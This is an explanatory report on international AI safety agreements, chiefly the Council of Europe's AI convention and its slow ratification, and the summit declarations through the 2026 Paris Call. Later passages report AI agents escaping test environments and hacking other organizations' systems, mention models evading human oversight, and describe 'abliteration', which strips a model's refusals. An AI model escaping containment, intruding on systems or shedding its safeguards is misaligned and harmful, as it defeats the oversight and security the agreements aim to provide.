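# How international agreements on AI safety standards gain adoption when states and developers choose the means

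## What does it mean to agree on aims and leave the means to each party?

International agreements on AI safety are texts in which governments, and sometimes AI companies, commit to reducing the dangers of advanced models. Those dangers include misuse, such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons, and malfunction, the gravest form of which is people losing control of a system. Governments have produced many such texts since 2019, including one binding treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention. Scholefield, Martin and Barten noted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) that many of these efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles.

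Suppose ten states agree that powerful AI models must be "tested before release" but specify nothing more. One passes a law that bans releasing a powerful model without a licence, which the regulator grants only if the model has been tested. Another already has a law that makes sellers liable for dangerous products, and its government decides that the law covers AI models too. A third asks its companies to publish their own test rules. All three governments can claim to be doing what they agreed to do.

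The ten have made a flexible agreement, one that fixes shared aims and leaves the choice of means to each party.

### Who ends up choosing

The agreement lets each state decide what kind of rule to write, if any. The state then decides how much to leave to the frontier developers on its territory, the companies that build the most capable general models. If a state requires licenses, its regulator can decide nearly everything itself, including which tests are run, who runs them, and what result blocks a release. A state that asks companies to publish their own rules leaves all of these decisions to them. The companies make them in their safety frameworks, documents that set out how a developer will test its models and what it will do when they reach dangerous capabilities.

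That second step matters a good deal. Developers, private auditors and public bodies can all test models. Scholefield and colleagues report that some developers argue they get the most out of a test because they know their own systems best. But developers also have a conflict of interest when a bad result would delay a product. It would be hard to take the choice away from them by writing the right test into the treaty. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, has stated that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

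Developers can also take a short route and sign an international text themselves. This text cannot be a treaty in the ordinary sense, because the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that governs other treaties, defines a treaty as an agreement between states. But a company can endorse a non-binding text, alone or alongside governments. If developers publicly promise to test before release, for example, no parliament has to act, and a developer can join even if its home state has refused to. However, no domestic law backs the promise unless a state later writes one.

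### Treaty or declaration

The ten states could have put the same sentence into a treaty or into a political declaration, a text that governments or companies endorse without legal obligation. A text's title does not determine which it is. Under the United Nations' Vienna Convention, a written agreement between states is a treaty if international law governs it, "whatever its particular designation". The United Nations climate secretariat likewise told negotiators in the UNFCCC's *Possible Features of a Protocol or Another Legal Instrument* (1996) that calling a text a convention or a protocol has no significance in treaty law.

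Whether an agreement is legally binding depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves. Sometimes they make this explicit, as when the states behind the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an accord on European security, specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. Otherwise lawyers have to infer the intention from the wording, the form and the negotiating history. Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on codifying international law, warned against the common mistake of thinking that a text is non-binding because no court can enforce it. A text is non-binding because it is political in nature or because it comes under domestic law instead of international law.

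The distinction between binding and non-binding agreements is unclear enough that the Commission is still working on it. In June 2026 its drafting committee put forward five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements, and Fife (2026) introduced them. In remarks on the Council of Europe's website, the Commission's rapporteur on the topic said the aim was to clarify what states already do, and thought that governments might need a more practical way to tell the two kinds of text apart.

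### Four stages of adoption

Suppose the ten choose a treaty. Adoption then has four stages: signing, ratifying, writing domestic rules and complying.

All ten sign at one ceremony. By signing, each state expresses support for the text and an intention to consider joining, but it is not yet obliged to carry the treaty out. Some treaties let a signature bind at once, but according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) this is rare when many states take part. A signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Outlawing testing would presumably breach that duty, but doing nothing would not.

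Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts the treaty as binding. Acceptance, approval and accession have the same effect, according to the glossary of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency; accession is the usual route for a state that never signed. Even after parliament has voted in favor, the government must deposit a document with whoever keeps the treaty, often the UN Secretary-General, and there is generally no deadline for doing so. Even then, the treaty may not yet bind anyone. The ten states have agreed that it will take effect, or enter into force, once five of them have ratified it. Without that provision, the default rule would have delayed entry into force until all ten had ratified.

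Domestic rules come third in the list, but states often make them before ratifying. The United Nations handbook says that signature and ratification are separated partly to give states time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires. So the licensing state spends two years on its bill and then ratifies. The product-law state ratifies within four months because its government sees no need for new laws. The third state ratifies and then sends its companies a letter. A government can be slow to ratify because it takes the treaty seriously, or quick because it plans no change.

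A party complies when it does what it promised. Under the United Nations' Vienna Convention, a party must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to. An AI agreement involves two promises to check, because developers answer to the state and the state answers to the other parties. If a company in the licensing state releases a model without a licence and the regulator fines it, the company has broken the law but the state has arguably kept the treaty. The product-law state is harder to judge. If its officials have never asked a developer for a test result, the words "tested before release" don't settle whether the state has breached the treaty.

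### Three scales

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposes three scales for classifying agreements, which help identify what is loose about one that sets aims and leaves the means to each party.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds. It ranges from an unconditional command to an explicit statement that the parties do not intend to be legally bound. Drafters can weaken a duty by adding an escape clause or making it conditional. The UN climate convention, for example, has its parties act after considering their own development priorities.

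Precision is the degree to which a rule makes unambiguous what a party must do, in both the aim and the means.

Delegation is the authority that the parties grant to third parties, such as courts, arbitrators or international agencies, to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. It does not mean leaving choices to states or developers, which happens mostly where delegation is low. When no court or agency can interpret a vague rule, the actors it is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves.

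Abbott and colleagues coded a range of agreements as high or low on each scale:

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |
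| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

The coding is coarse (elsewhere in the same article the Helsinki act is only "moderately precise"), but it is good enough to place the ten states' treaty beside the 1985 ozone convention. Both are binding and vague, and neither puts anyone in charge of interpreting it.

An agreement can be exact about the aim and still leave the means open, so flexibility does not require vagueness. The 1985 sulphur protocol, an air-pollution treaty, required each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993, but let each party choose how. The ten states could move some way in that direction. They could list the dangerous capabilities to test for. They could also define "powerful" by the computation used in training, as the European Union's AI Act does with a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.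 However, the thresholds in the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. An AI agreement can separate aim from means as the sulphur protocol did, but there is no unit for a model's safety comparable to tonnes of sulphur.

None of the scales measures an agreement's depth, which is how far it requires its parties to depart from what they would have done anyway. A declaration and a treaty can have identical content, and a precise rule can be weak. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a speed limit of 55. A state can comply perfectly with a shallow agreement by carrying on as before.

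### Two designs that postpone the hard part

Negotiators who cannot agree on detail often choose a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves more specific rules for later. Those rules typically take the form of protocols, according to *Framework convention*, an entry in InforMEA's glossary of environmental law. This year the ten states might accept the general duty to test, and in three years they might negotiate a protocol on biological-weapons tests, which each could choose whether to join. The attraction, according to *Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000), a paper from the tobacco negotiations, is that states need not resolve every issue in a single document. The same advantage applies to AI. The danger is that states never agree on the later protocols, and one proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed is to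 list the planned protocols at the start, with timetables for negotiating them.

Under pledge and review, each party chooses its own target as well as the means, which any flexible agreement leaves to the parties. Each party then reports on its target, and others examine the reports. The Paris Agreement on climate change is the best-known example. Our ten states would each file a testing plan, and every two years the other nine would read the results and comment.

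### Objecting, reserving, and objecting to a reservation

A government may object to the testing treaty on political grounds. Its industry minister might complain that the text will slow domestic companies, and the government might skip the ceremony or let the bill sit in committee. Such objections can strongly affect whether a treaty succeeds, but they generally change nobody's legal duties. The one exception is that a state that has already signed can free itself from the signatory's interim duty by making clear that it will not join.

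A reservation is a statement, made when a state joins a treaty, that excludes or changes the legal effect of part of the treaty for that state. For example, one of the ten could ratify but exclude models built for its armed forces. The United Nations' Vienna Convention allows this unless the treaty prohibits the reservation or permits only certain others, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A reservation exempting every model made by a state's own developers would probably fail on that last ground. A state that makes a reservation when signing must confirm it when ratifying, and it can withdraw the reservation at any time.

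Another party may then formally object in writing to the reservation excluding military models, even if it supports the treaty itself. The treaty still enters into force between the two states unless the objecting state definitely says otherwise, but the provisions affected by the reservation do not apply between them to the extent of the reservation. A state that does not object within twelve months of learning of the reservation is ordinarily considered to have accepted it.

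Flexible agreements give states less reason to make reservations. The state that used product law needed no reservation against licensing because the agreement did not require licensing.

### Why leave the means open at all

States differ in law, in capacity and in what they want. A government with a strong product-safety regime may see no point in adding a licensing office. Another may have no staff who can evaluate a frontier model. The United Nations handbook quotes the Secretary-General, who observed in 2000 that many countries could not take full part in treaties because they lacked expertise and resources, especially where they needed new legislation. Some governments also do not want others to write their industrial policy. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000), which discusses treaties of all kinds, found that states and firms often prefer arrangements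 with less obligation, precision or delegation. A text that insisted on licensing might have attracted one of the ten signatures.

A persistent worry about such agreements is that a party can join and change nothing. Climate policy has the longest experience of this problem. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, observed that some national pledges resembled business as usual, and described an outcome in which governments use the agreement as cover to carry on much as before, with their reputations intact. Reviewing pledges does not necessarily solve the problem. In a 2016 laboratory experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, summarised in *Beyond Pledge and Review*, reviewing voluntary pledges affected the targets that participants announced but often did not bring their contributions into line with those targets. The experiment had no voters, regulators or rival companies, so it cannot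 predict how governments would behave over AI. But AI pledges could also go unfulfilled, and this would be harder to detect because outsiders can estimate a country's emissions but usually cannot watch a company test a model.

Under the ten states' current text, the state that relies on its old product law has ratified without changing anything. That law may be producing thorough tests or none, but in a tally of ratifications the state counts as much as the one that spent two years on a licensing bill. Drafters can leave less room for this without dictating the means. According to the UNFCCC note, a 1970s convention on marine pollution let each party choose its own measures but required it to take account of the latest technical developments. The ten states could borrow that clause, or require each party to report which models underwent which tests.

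## Why has the first binding AI treaty been signed by 21 parties and ratified by one?

The nearest real counterpart to the ten states' testing treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. News coverage since then does not appear to have reported another. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, so it is not yet binding.

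Governments gave up little by signing. The treaty gives them wide latitude in how to carry it out, especially in how they deal with private companies, and they do not have to decide until they ratify.

### What the parties agree to do

The treaty concerns threats to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers risk assessment and testing before release, which any AI safety agreement would need, but it does not mention people losing control of an AI system.

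The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) requires each party to apply seven principles in its own legal system: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The duties vary in strength. Each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures to respect human dignity. For reliability, it takes measures "as appropriate", and for safe innovation (supervised environments for experiments), the treaty only calls on it to act. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it, contest its decisions and complain to an authority, but each party decides what counts as significant.

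The word "maintain" seems to cover measures a state already has. In the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, the drafters wrote that existing measures may be just as sufficient as new ones. They accepted legislation, official guidance, court decisions and industry agreements as possible measures. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is the best public guide to what the drafters meant. On that reading, the state that relied on its old product law could join without passing a new law.

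Article 16 is the part of the treaty closest to the ten states' agreement. It requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These measures must reflect how severe and how likely the harm is, apply throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before first use and after any significant change. The treaty does not specify which tests to use, who runs them or what counts as failing. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban, but it decides for itself which ones.

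The drafters wrote in the treaty's explanatory report that where a system makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, human oversight should ensure, where appropriate, that the system has built-in limits it cannot override and that it responds to its operator. The treaty's articles contain nothing so specific.

The treaty also has large exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities follow international law. The treaty does not cover national defense. It also excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights. It does cover ordinary policing. The research exemption could matter a good deal for frontier AI, because a developer might argue that it covers a powerful model still in internal testing.

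Once the treaty is in force, the parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties, with no fixed schedule. The conference can recommend how to interpret a vague clause, and the drafters expected parties to take its recommendations into account in good faith, but it cannot issue binding orders. Each party must report within two years of joining, in a format the conference will choose, and must give an independent domestic body the powers and resources to oversee compliance. On the scales of Abbott and colleagues, these terms place the treaty next to the 1985 ozone convention, as binding but imprecise and delegating little authority. The treaty allows only one reservation, for federal states whose central government does not control every relevant law.

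### How the choice on private companies works

Article 3(1)(a) requires every party to apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. This includes a company contracted by a welfare ministry to run an AI system that helps assess benefit claims.

The same company also offers a chatbot to the public, which is covered by Article 3(1)(b). Every party "shall address risks and impacts" from such private AI activities in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. A party can apply the principles, remedies and risk duties in Chapters II to VI to private actors, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can amend the declaration at any time. Either way, it must still meet its existing international human rights obligations.

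"Other appropriate measures" is a broad category. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that a party need not pass new legislation and that voluntary measures can count. A government that persuaded its developers to publish safety frameworks could argue that it had met its obligation. The drafters expected parties that choose "other measures" to develop their approaches over time, but set no deadline or standard.

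The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* called this "a get-out clause for the private sector". That slightly overstates the law, since no party may simply ignore private AI. In practice, though, the difference could be small until the Conference of the Parties, or another body, clarifies what "appropriate" means.

### Who asked for the choice, and who opposed it

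The Council of Europe keeps states' negotiating positions confidential. Hoxtell (2025) pieced them together in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* from interviews and press reports, so the account covers the broad positions well but has less detail on which states changed position and when.

The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, including work that companies do for public agencies. Congress had not settled on an approach to private AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. US negotiators therefore wanted an opt-in, under which the treaty would leave companies out unless a party chose to include them. Canada, Japan and the UK backed them.

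The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with an opt-out that a party would have to use openly. Commission officials argued that leaving companies out would undermine the treaty, and the opt-out also matched the EU's draft AI Act. But the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious text. The AI Act would bind European companies whatever the treaty said, so a looser treaty would make little difference within the EU.

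The early drafts applied to AI activities by both public and private actors. The July 2023 draft no longer regulated private actors directly, and after its release company representatives largely stopped attending the plenary meetings. According to Hoxtell, US companies expected no new rules from the treaty, and companies in the EU would face the AI Act anyway.

Hoxtell describes the final text as a win for the opt-in. That is right about the detailed duties, which apply to private companies only if a party chooses, but every party still has a general duty to address risks from the private sector. The Commission also won the requirement that parties declare their choice.

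Civil society groups opposed the compromise. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, argued that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal". The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had earlier asked for a treaty "addressed to all stakeholders", as it recalled when it welcomed the finished draft. Civil society and industry sent 68 observers to the negotiations, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text.

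The sides were reversed on national security. US officials wanted the treaty to cover it so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had not authorized the Commission to agree, because they had just insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act. The US gave way, so each side secured an exemption that the other had argued against. Both exemptions cover uses of AI that critics consider among the most dangerous.

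Letting states opt in to covering private companies probably helped win signatures. US negotiators said Washington could sign only with the opt-in, and the US signed on the first day. It is harder to tell whether Canada, Japan and the UK would have stayed away without it.

### Three declarations

Three of the 21 signatories have filed declarations under Article 3(1)(b), and Overheid.nl reproduces them in full.

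On the day it signed, Norway declared in a single sentence that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. It named no law. Ukraine, which signed in May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures" and did not name any. Apart from a paragraph on Russian-occupied territory, Ukraine's declaration mostly repeats the wording of the article.

The EU filed its declaration when it ratified. Like Norway, it will apply Chapters II to VI, and it will apply them to private actors that market, supply or use AI systems in the Union. It will do this by implementing the AI Act, supplemented by other EU law where relevant.

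The drafters wanted these declarations to provide legal certainty and transparency. Of the three, only the EU's lets an outsider look up the rules a company will face. The four governments that pressed for the choice, the US, Canada, Japan and the UK, have not yet declared how they will use it.

### Carrying out a treaty with a law that already exists

The AI Act places duties on those who supply and use AI systems, sorts the systems by risk and bans some practices, while the treaty places duties on governments and has no risk categories. A system that falls outside the act's high-risk category might still interfere with someone's rights, and the EU would then have to rely on its data protection or anti-discrimination law to meet its treaty duties. Under the proposed decision on ratification, reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU would carry out the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and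 other relevant EU law, so officials evidently saw no need for a separate implementing law.

Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) note in *Regulating AI from Europe* that the EU's AI Act and the treaty reached their final form almost simultaneously in the summer of 2024. Hoxtell's interviewees said that Commission officials deliberately slowed the treaty talks in 2022, while the act was at a critical stage, until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate. Those officials knew that complying with the act would satisfy the treaty.

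The treaty therefore has very little depth for the EU. It mainly adds an international duty to keep rules that the EU had already adopted for its own reasons, and a duty to report on them. The ratification is good evidence that a party with a suitable law can join without changing it, but it is no evidence that the treaty changed anyone's behavior.

The EU signed the treaty in 2024 and took just over 20 months to ratify it. The European Commission (2025) proposed ratification in June 2025. In early 2026 the European Parliament cleared the way for ratification by giving its consent, with 455 votes to 101 and 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting that the Council of Europe (2026) hosted in Chișinău.

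### The record so far

| When they signed | Signatories | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, UK, US | 10 |
| November 2024 to May 2025 | Montenegro, Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine | 16 |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania | 21 |

At least three of the five ratifications must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three.

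The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, and none of them has signed separately. A Council of Europe leaflet lists all G7 members as signatories, which is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy. All 27 EU members belong to the Council of Europe and make up more than half of its membership. If they continue to leave the treaty to the EU, the three required ratifications must come from the other 19 members, of which 15 have signed. Those 15 range in size from the UK to San Marino, and several are small states with few officials to spare for AI policy.

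The treaty needs four more ratifications to enter into force. All four could come from European states, so it could enter into force without the US or Japan. It would take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four states ratified in December 2026, the treaty would bind them and the EU from 1 April 2027.

The delay also keeps other countries out. Until the treaty is in force, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the 11 other states that took part in the negotiations can sign. Other countries, such as India and Brazil, can join only after that, and only if every existing party agrees to invite them.

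Some websites misreport which countries have ratified the treaty. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) said that the UK, France and Norway had ratified it and that it would enter into force that November, but none of the three had ratified it.

### Why the other 20 have not ratified

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who offers two explanations, slow domestic procedure and political caution. Once the treaty is in force, the Conference of the Parties can start interpreting it and monitoring how parties carry it out. Governments that treat AI as industrial policy and national security may not want that, especially if their competitors hold back. Signing already gives them the reputation of supporting the first binding AI treaty.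 Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal.

Both explanations are plausible, and they can look the same from outside. The procedural one is somewhat weaker than usual because the treaty lets governments rely on existing law and voluntary measures, which should not require years of legislation. But a government still has to designate an independent oversight body, check that people have remedies, and decide what to declare about private companies. Eighteen of the 20 have not filed that declaration. A clause that made signing easier may have postponed a difficult domestic argument until ratification.

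The EU's 20 months give a rough yardstick. The EU had its law ready, though it also had to bring along 27 governments and a parliament, so a single state might be quicker. The signatories look rather different against it:

- **Switzerland and Japan** signed in early 2025. By early December 2026 Switzerland had waited about as long as the EU did, and Japan nearly two months longer. Ordinary procedure could account for both, and little in the public record points to a change of heart.
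- **Norway** has waited 27 months, but it was the first signatory to commit to the stricter route on private companies. A government planning to do little would hardly have volunteered for that. Norway also takes part in the EU's internal market, so it may want to settle how the AI Act applies at home before it ratifies. That last point is a guess.
- **The UK** has also waited 27 months. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, the government must lay the treaty before both Houses of Parliament before it can ratify. Ministers decide when to do that, so the delay looks more like low priority than a procedural obstacle. The UK also argued for the lighter option on companies, which should have left it with less to prepare.
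- **The US** is the clearest case of lost will. The Biden administration negotiated and signed the treaty and left office less than five months later. The Trump administration rescinded the executive order on which much of the US negotiating position rested, and it has opposed global AI rules.

North Macedonia's government praised the treaty's flexibility but openly described procedural steps that would delay ratification. When the country signed in May 2026, Justice Minister Igor Filkov particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to each state's legal system and institutions, which he called crucial for effective implementation. Meta.mk reported that a pre-ratification analysis and work to align national law would come next, with experts and civil society taking part.

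Delays of this length are not unusual for the Council of Europe. Its data protection convention opened in January 1981 and entered into force in 1985, and its Budapest Convention on cybercrime took more than two years to enter into force. The organization and the steps toward ratification are much the same for the AI treaty, so two years without entry into force is weak evidence that it has failed. The delay is more worrying for AI, though, because AI models now change far more in two years than databases did in the early 1980s.

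Governments have one reason to ratify early. The Conference of the Parties must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and only parties will take part in that decision. Those rules will shape how parties report. A government worried about what the conference might demand would have more influence over it as a party, but this has not yet persuaded any state to ratify.

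## What have governments promised in declarations on AI safety, and who has joined?

A leader can endorse a political declaration on the day it appears without asking parliament. This helps explain why governments have produced many declarations while the Council of Europe's treaty is still not in force. Six declarations issued since November 2023 deal wholly or partly with the safety of advanced AI. The table shows how many governments joined each one at or soon after its launch, and how six large AI powers responded.

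| Text | Governments | US | China | UK | France | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
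| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organizations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries | No | No | Unconfirmed | Yes | No | No |

All six powers signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, where governments promised very little. China has joined only the general texts, as would be expected if specific demands drive large powers away. The US record fits that explanation less well. The Biden administration signed the fairly specific Seoul statement, and the Trump administration refused the much vaguer Paris statement nine months later. The number of signatures also depends on the size of the meeting, since a summit with a hundred delegations will collect more than a video call with nine governments, whatever the text.

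### The summit texts, 2023 to 2026

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the summit's declaration, governments recognized substantial risks from deliberate misuse of AI and from unintended problems of control, as Computer Weekly reported. They agreed to study those risks together and develop policies in response, and accepted that approaches could differ with national circumstances and law. The declaration left the means open, with no required test, threshold or deadline.

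The Bletchley declaration mattered mostly for who signed it, including both the US and China (Dawn, *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit*). The next day, a smaller group of governments, without China, went further and backed a chair's statement on testing models before and after release.

At the follow-up summit in Seoul, leaders endorsed a general declaration on 21 May 2024, published by the UK government, which called for more cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusivity. They annexed a statement on the science of AI safety. Ten countries and the EU backed it, according to the version released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024): Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They praised the public institutes that some of them had set up to study and test AI, and promised to coordinate that work. The institutes' network, now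 called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is one of the more durable results of these summits.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued their own statement the next day. China attended but did not sign. The ministers said they would work with companies to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. Their examples included a model that helps a non-state group build a chemical or biological weapon, and a model that evades human oversight. They did not set any thresholds in Seoul, but planned to develop proposals before the next summit, in France.

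The February 2025 AI Action Summit in France had a broader agenda. Its statement covered access to AI, jobs, energy use and sustainability as well as safety, and it contained no thresholds. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes China, India, Japan and Brazil. The US and the UK declined to sign, for different reasons. CSIS also noted that the summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which made consensus much harder.

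India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 went further in the same direction. Eighty-six countries, including China, and two international organizations joined its declaration, and the US and the UK rejoined. Most of the declaration was about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary initiatives such as shared tools and platforms. Governments endorsed secure and trustworthy AI in general terms but made no concrete commitment to test frontier models.

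The number of signatories roughly tripled over these four summits, but the later texts omitted the specific safety promise that ministers had made in Seoul.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. By September, Anthropic and Meta had also revealed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched a short appeal. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre described it as a response to concerns from people at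 AI companies.

The text is less than a page long. In the version on the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders address three audiences:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organizations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
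- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

The word "mandatory" appears in the request to companies, but the leaders do not ask governments, including their own, to pass a law. A company can make a test compulsory for its own staff, but it can drop the rule later and cannot bind its competitors. A signatory could read the sentence as a reason to legislate or as advice to industry. EU members among the signatories already have the AI Act, so they may not need to do anything new. Kenya and Kazakhstan, by contrast, have no leading frontier developer on their territory to regulate.

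The leaders agreed that thresholds were needed but, like the ministers who had promised in Seoul two years earlier to work on them, did not propose any. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal creates no agency or global testing regime, and that governments would have to negotiate these later.

The passage on the institution is the most ambitious part, and also the loosest. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The text commits nobody to a body of that kind. It asks UN member states to "explore creating" an institution, without specifying whether it would be part of the UN, have inspectors, or be bound by a treaty. Leaving the form open gives governments that distrust the UN one less reason to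 reject the idea, but it also means that 20 countries can support an institution while imagining different ones. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal the same day.

The first list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed):

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the European Commission
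- **Middle East and Central Asia:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Canada and Singapore

The appeal stayed open to other leaders. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries that had joined, besides the Commission, when the Dutch government published the appeal a day later. She noted that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing. These include the home governments of nearly all the leading frontier developers. Canada, home to Cohere, is a partial exception.

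A month later, on 20 October, the Group of Seven's digital ministers met online and issued a chair's statement on frontier AI that included a specialist high-level group as one option for further work, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*. A chair's statement is weaker than a declaration because the chair issues it and the members do not individually sign it.

### The Paris Call puts companies and states on one text

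French President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 people on 9 November 2026, most of them by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. They included heads of government, researchers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The meeting followed up on talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). It ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

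The main novelty of the Paris text is that companies and governments both signed it, and some of its sentences apply to both. At Seoul, companies made their promises in a separate document. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which were on opposite sides of the July break-in, both signed the Paris text.

The strength of the promises varies a good deal. Some passages begin with "commit", while others only "recognize" or "acknowledge" something. Taken from the full text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the main ones are:

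| Subject | Who promises | What they promise | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Governments, researchers, developers | To establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | Which tests to run, and what counts as failing |
| Published results | All signatories | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Who decides what is sensitive |
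| Outside testers | Developers | To support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where appropriate and proportionate to the risk | When it is appropriate, and how much access testers get |
| Shutdown | Developers | To have mechanisms that stop models within their control, including during training and internal use | What should trigger a shutdown |
| Incidents | Governments, researchers, developers | To share information and early warnings; they only "recognize the value" of common incident categories | What must be reported, how fast and to whom |
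| Liability | Governments | To recognize that the law should clarify responsibility for large-scale damage | Who pays |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | To offer secure, confidential channels for raising systemic risks | Which body runs them |

The shutdown promise is the most specific. It covers models in training and models that a company uses only internally, which the Council of Europe's treaty may exempt as research. An outsider could in principle check whether a company has a shutdown mechanism and whether it works.

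The words "within their control" limit this promise. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can run a copy that the company can't switch off. Several signatories, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, publish weights for some of their models. On this problem, developers only acknowledge the risk that someone will remove a model's safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which edits the model so that it stops refusing requests. They add that open models have benefits worth preserving.

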